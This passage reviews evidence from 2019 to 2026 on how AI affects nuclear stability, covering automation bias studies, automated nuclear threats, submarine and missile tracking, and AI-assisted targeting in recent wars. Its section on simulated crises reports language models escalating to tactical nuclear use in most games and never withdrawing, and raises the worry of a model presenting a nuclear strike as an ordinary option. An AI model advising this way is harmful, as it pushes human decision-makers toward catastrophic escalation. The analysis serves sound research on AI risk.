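There is also no way to verify the pledges. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether software wrote the assessment on a general's screen, and an update could change whether it does overnight. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's director, called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He suggested technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. He also worried that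 commanders under pressure would choose from an algorithm's list of options and never consider any others.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Even when a promise of human control is kept, it helps only if the person in the loop notices when the machine is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to recommendations, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to identify an aeroplane as their own country's or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten harder rounds with at most ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. After answering, most received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly correct or incorrect, and came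 from an AI or a human analyst described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

People changed their answer 23% of the time after getting advice. There were only two possible answers, so if right and wrong recommendations were equally common, the adviser would have disagreed with people in about half the rounds. That would mean people changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

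How often people deferred to the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. They estimated that people with the lowest scores switched 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% among people with the highest scores. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19%, 29% and 22%. People seem to trust AI more once they know a little about it, then become warier as they learn more. The fall is less certain than the rise because few people had high scores. The average score was 0.23, against a maximum of 0.86, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both knowledge questions entirely right.

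People followed the human adviser slightly more often than the AI when both were described as well tested, but preferred the AI when both were described as still in testing. Perhaps they expected an untrained person to make more mistakes than unfinished software.

One weakness of the experiment as a measure of automation bias is that it counted every change of answer the same way, whether a participant corrected a mistake on good advice or abandoned a right answer on bad advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The results are therefore better evidence of who defers to machines than of how often deference does harm.

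The participants were also not soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn argued that this mattered little, since fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to behave differently from the public. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias, which it attributed partly to training. This is the best evidence against the pessimistic reading of expectation 5, but it applies to individuals. The same study warns that senior organisations can also cause harm through the systems they choose and the way they use them. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, were trained soldiers, but their organisation had taught them to trust the radar.

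In 2026, Horowitz described how militaries might first trust a new technology too much because of hype, then too little because of disappointment, and finally about as much as it deserves. In the second stage, people may refuse to use a tool that has since become good. In the theory from his 2023 paper with Kahn, familiarity with a mature technology instead led to a steadier kind of overconfidence.

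The optimistic ending depends on feedback about errors. A pilot learns within seconds whether an autopilot has made a mistake, and an air force learns over thousands of flights when to rely on it. Missile-warning crews could learn how often the software gives false alarms, but without real attacks they couldn't learn how often it would miss one. Nuclear forces might stay in one of the first two stages for a long time without knowing which one.

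### Language models in simulated crises

Chatbots raise the question of how good their advice would be. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. News reports emphasized the finding that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. This is the share of games, not of decisions, in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one meant for limited use such as on a battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give in or withdraw.

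There are good reasons not to read these results as a forecast. Every game began in a severe crisis between nuclear powers and included nuclear options on a ladder of possible moves, so the models did not have to come up with nuclear use unprompted. They also faced no real consequences for it. Their behaviour depended partly on the setting, and GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Payne had no human players to compare the models with, and he argued that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all three, and no government has proposed letting a chatbot decide on nuclear use.

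The more realistic worry is that a model advising a tired official could treat a limited nuclear strike as an ordinary move and list it as an option, with a well-written argument for it. The simulations included no such official, so they can't show whether a person would have refused.

Expectation 5 has held up. "A Stable Nuclear Future?" made the modest claim that people in the loop sometimes approve a machine's errors, and confidence in that claim is high. Much of the evidence is older than the paper or comes from outside nuclear forces, where AI-supported targeting in the 2026 Iran war has raised the same concern. How often people at a nuclear post would approve such errors is unknown, and the military academy results suggest that training could make this less frequent than the accidents imply.

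### Would anyone believe an automated threat?

The sixth expectation was that a government would struggle to make an automated nuclear threat believable. Horowitz later helped test part of this idea in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), which surveyed over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries against certain kinds of military help. Some read a vague threat, some an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, and some an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

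The argument for automation comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A leader who threatens nuclear war may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. A computer's response doesn't depend on that risk unless somebody has programmed it to, so an automated threat ought to be more convincing.

The results partly agreed. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the Russian threat, and it made MPs 9 points more likely to back down. Yet MPs did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, so it is unclear why they would back down. They may have feared it more without finding it more believable, or the 9-point difference may be partly due to chance because the sample was so small. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves called the evidence for automation "somewhat inconsistent". The public, but not MPs, also thought automation would make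 an accidental launch more likely.

Threatening in this way also had disadvantages for Russia. The automated threat raised public support for military spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament, compared with a vague threat. A government that automated its threats to win one crisis could therefore face a better-armed opponent in the next.

The survey did not test the paper's main doubt, which is whether a government could convince rivals that it had handed control to an automated system. Respondents were told that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to prove it. Showing rivals the code would help them attack the system, and they would still wonder about a hidden off switch, since any sensible leader would want one.

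It is too early to judge Expectation 6, because no state has openly relied on an automated launch system in a crisis and tried to prove that the system works. The nearest case, North Korea's 2022 law, slightly supports the paper, because the announcement alone did not establish that a machine would launch the weapons.

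## Conventional autonomous weapons and nuclear risk

Horowitz and his co-authors expected states to automate conventional weapons more readily than nuclear ones. In their last three expectations, they described how conventional weapons could still make nuclear war more likely. They thought AI was unlikely to make a disarming strike feasible, but that fear of one might still lead governments to take dangerous precautions (expectation 7).

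### Are nuclear arsenals getting easier to find?

A country can protect its nuclear weapons by hardening their shelters, hiding them or building a lot of them. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argued that computers were undermining the first two methods and that arms cuts had weakened the third. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. They put the 2017 figure at 80% for the navy's larger warhead, though their own summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives about 90%. Better aim also allows smaller bombs. In their model of a strike on five imaginary North Korean sites, ten large warheads killed millions of people, while twenty very small ones killed about as many as a conventional attack might.

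Hidden weapons were harder to target, but radar satellites could by then detect moving trucks. Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's roads and calculated that American and allied satellites could pass over as often as every 24 minutes, with a view of about 90% of the road network. They also noted that during the Cold War the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. The Soviet navy needed more than a decade to develop good countermeasures.

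They conceded that radar satellites alone could not solve the problem of locating mobile missiles, and that a modern, well-run submarine was still very hard to find. North Korea is also far smaller than Russia or China.

Horowitz and his co-authors replied that finding a weapon is only the first step in destroying it. A truck can move or hide between one satellite's pass and the next. The 24-minute figure is also based on all the satellites working, which is more realistic for a surprise attack in peacetime than for a nuclear strike late in a conventional war, when the defender would already be jamming sensors and setting out decoys.

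Submarines are even harder targets. A navy has to detect an object, identify it as a missile submarine, fix its position, track it until an armed ship or aircraft comes within range, and then hit it. This can take hours or even days. Small underwater drones are cheap, but they have little room for sensors and power, so each can search only a short distance before returning to recharge. Gliders that draw energy from the sea can stay out much longer but are too slow to follow a submarine. Covering even part of an ocean would therefore take an enormous number of drones. They would also have difficulty sharing what they found, because underwater messages travel only short distances and carry little data, and surface relays are easier to jam.

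Watching narrow passages would take fewer sensors, but the paper argued that only Chinese and British submarines have to use them to reach their main targets. China also has land-based missiles that can reach the same targets. The defender could destroy or deceive the sensors, and the attacker would have to succeed against every submarine at nearly the same time, before the rest of the fleet reacted.

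### The survival arithmetic

A calculation with invented numbers shows how hard it is to destroy every mobile launcher. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, and on average five survive. At 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is still only about 37%. The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% per launcher to raise that chance to 90%.

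The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the attacker used a single tracking method that worked against either every launcher or none, a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would also be a 95% chance of destroying them all. Lieber and Press called hiding a "fail deadly" strategy because of this kind of danger. An arsenal could go from safe to vulnerable almost overnight, and its owner might not notice.

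Missile defence would also change the result. For an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, a shield certain to stop ten missiles would raise the chance of escaping retaliation from 0.6% to about 99%, if each launcher carried one single-warhead missile. A single submarine, however, can carry as many as 200 warheads, and no shield certain to stop ten missiles exists. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

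*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence institute NIDS, describes the optimists' position that even a vulnerable arsenal deters. A leader might not attack even with good odds of success, because the penalty for failure is so high.

### What a large AI lead could change

The newest objections start from the possibility that AI will speed up science and engineering in general. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warned of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warned that AI-based intelligence could make missiles and submarines much easier to locate. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains how the search would work in more detail than either paper.

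Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. But if AI did most of the engineering, a country with a large lead in AI might build military hardware at a tenth of the cost by the mid-2030s, while its rival still paid the old prices. It could then afford radar satellites to look for the faint wakes that submarines sometimes leave on the surface, laser satellites to detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them. It could also afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived the strike.

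The tenfold cost saving is the weakest step in the argument. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between about half and two-thirds of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and factory work. Pimpale expects some savings there because a $100,000 satellite instrument may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components, but this is a guess about a whole industry.

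A better argument is based on how long submarines take to build and how long they serve. The first American Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that an adversary with much faster science might find weaknesses more quickly than a navy could fix them. But the adversary would also have to build the equipment to exploit them. Perry World House (2026), a centre at Horowitz's university, argues that how fast militaries absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves, and that they absorb it slowly.

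Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that many countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An attacker also can't rehearse a strike on every submarine at once, so a president would have to trust an untested claim that the AI had found them all. Lalwani and Winter-Levy were less sure about cyberattacks on command networks, which might at least delay retaliation, and they accepted that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. The pace of that progress is central to the disagreement. Defenders have countered new search methods before, but the Soviet case shows that doing so can take years.

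### Evidence from Iran and China

No public evidence since 2019 shows that any navy can track all of a rival's modern missile submarines. The US Navy's research office has run Task Force Ocean, a project that aimed to train AI to track better than people do. Horowitz mentioned it in 2026 when describing how AI might weaken confidence in second-strike capabilities, but he reported no breakthrough.

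There is more evidence about mobile missiles. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, about a third of Iran's force, during its June 2025 campaign. This was far better than the American hunt for Iraqi launchers in 1991. Israel had infiltrated Iran's military for years and smuggled in drones beforehand. Yet by Israel's own count about two-thirds of the launchers survived and Iran kept firing, which would have been a catastrophic failure against a nuclear power.

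CSIS also modelled an American nuclear strike on China. It expected none of China's present silos to survive, and at most two or three silo-based missiles to survive from a larger force in 2035. China's mobile missiles would be more likely to survive if they were already on high alert, but even then a strike in the 2030s could leave at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Those warheads could still devastate American cities. The attack would also require more warheads than the United States could spare if it had to keep half its deployed arsenal for Russia.

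The results support Lieber and Press on the vulnerability of silos, but that vulnerability comes mainly from accurate missiles rather than AI. They also show why a government might hedge. China's new silos would be of little use after an American first strike, which gives China a strong reason to launch on warning. Chinese strategists have written that they fear American conventional weapons, cyberattacks and missile defences, so AI is at most one of several motives.

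Expectation 7 has partly come true. As far as public evidence shows, AI has not made a disarming strike feasible, but confidence in this is moderate because a successful tracking method would be kept secret. Some hedging has happened, but confidence that AI caused it is low. It is too early to judge Pimpale's forecast for the mid-2030s.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian nuclear-capable forces with cheap drones. Its agents hid the drones in cargo trucks near air bases as far away as the Amur region, on the Chinese border, and launched them remotely over Russia's mobile phone network. Ukraine said it destroyed at least ten heavy bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all, including some used for nuclear command and control, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). American officials told Reuters that week that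 they estimated up to 20 aircraft were hit and about ten destroyed. CSIS cites an upper estimate that 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers were damaged or destroyed, which counts only the few bombers thought fit to fly.

The drones were only partly autonomous. People flew them by remote control, and Ukraine's security service said some switched to AI when they lost signal and completed a planned route to the target. The attack is therefore better evidence about smuggling, cheap drones and poor base security than about machines choosing targets.

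The attack does not contradict expectation 7 either, because parked bombers stand in the open at known locations and Russia could still have retaliated with missiles from its silos, trucks and submarines. But the attack showed that a country without nuclear weapons could destroy part of a nuclear force by conventional means. Russia had warned that an attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it responded by launching about 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv, without renewing its open nuclear threats.

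### Drones, speed and the losing side

Expectation 8 was that faster warfare and conventional advantages might push the losing side towards nuclear use, unless the technology spread and evened out those advantages. Russia's official policy has since changed in a way consistent with this. Under the nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024, Russia could consider nuclear use if it had reliable information that a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons was crossing its border. The 2020 version mentioned attack drones as a danger to be deterred, but its equivalent condition for nuclear use covered only ballistic missiles. The 2024 doctrine also lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack, from a threat to the state's existence to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

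Drones were probably not the main reason for the change. Putin had announced it that September, during a dispute over whether Ukraine could fire Western long-range missiles into Russia. Ukraine has since sent large groups of drones across the border many times, and Russia has not used a nuclear weapon.

Russia probably came closest to using nuclear weapons in 2022. According to Foreign Affairs, Putin nearly resorted to tactical nuclear weapons as Ukrainian forces routed his army in the southeast. Advice from his generals and pressure from China and India seem to have helped dissuade him. This supports the idea that a nuclear power that is losing a war may turn to its nuclear weapons, but autonomous systems did not cause the rout.

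Drones did more to narrow the military gap between Russia and Ukraine than to widen it. They let Ukraine strike bases thousands of kilometres away, though Russia also learned to launch them by the hundred. Trinkunas and Lin, in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, note that fear of Russian escalation slowed American weapons deliveries, and that Ukraine responded by building more of its own long-range drones and missiles. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argued that narrowing such gaps could help because a weak nuclear power with better conventional forces would rely less on its nuclear weapons. But Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and drones reduced the conventional advantage of Russia, which did. In theory, that could make nuclear use more tempting for Russia.

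The 2026 war on Iran shows how much faster AI can make a conventional campaign. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. "A Stable Nuclear Future?" (2019) cited an early version of Maven, which sorted drone video, in its discussion of how AI might give leaders a clearer picture and more time.

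One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cited press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the role of AI in the strike remains unsettled.

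Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war is not evidence of how a nuclear power would react to losing that quickly. Israel, which is widely believed to have them, made no nuclear threat even after Iran targeted its Dimona reactor in March 2026, but it was not losing. Expectation 8 cannot yet be judged because no nuclear power has faced defeat by a rival with a decisive lead in autonomous weapons.

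### Escalation that nobody intended

There is no publicly documented case from 2020 to 2026 in which an autonomous weapon or cyber tool caused unintended escalation between nuclear powers. Trinkunas and Lin likewise judged that new technologies on the battlefield had "so far not yet contributed to nuclear escalation".

The India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025 was the most serious conflict between the two countries since 1999. Both sides sent drones across the border, and within days the fighting had escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. But governments ordered those strikes, and nobody has shown that a faulty drone or a hacked weapon caused any step of the escalation. Fear of nuclear war brought in outside powers, who helped end the fighting quickly.

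Two other incidents came closer to what the paper described. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and later dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedure. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the Americans brought the drone down in the water. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. Human error caused the Indian launch, and people were flying the Reaper remotely, so neither incident tests what happens when a machine chooses its own target. They do suggest that governments not already at war can keep an accident from escalating.

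In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early warding radars. American officials worried that Russia would see this as an attempt to blind its nuclear forces. Such an attack could start inadvertent escalation, but Ukraine had chosen the targets deliberately, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers a year later was more clearly deliberate, because Ukraine knew it was crossing a Russian red line.

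Expectation 9 cannot yet be judged either. It is very likely that no clear case is public, but much less certain that none has occurred, because two governments that had narrowly avoided a war would both have reasons to keep it quiet. Fully autonomous weapons have also had few chances to cause such an accident, since people still chose the targets in the best-known attacks.
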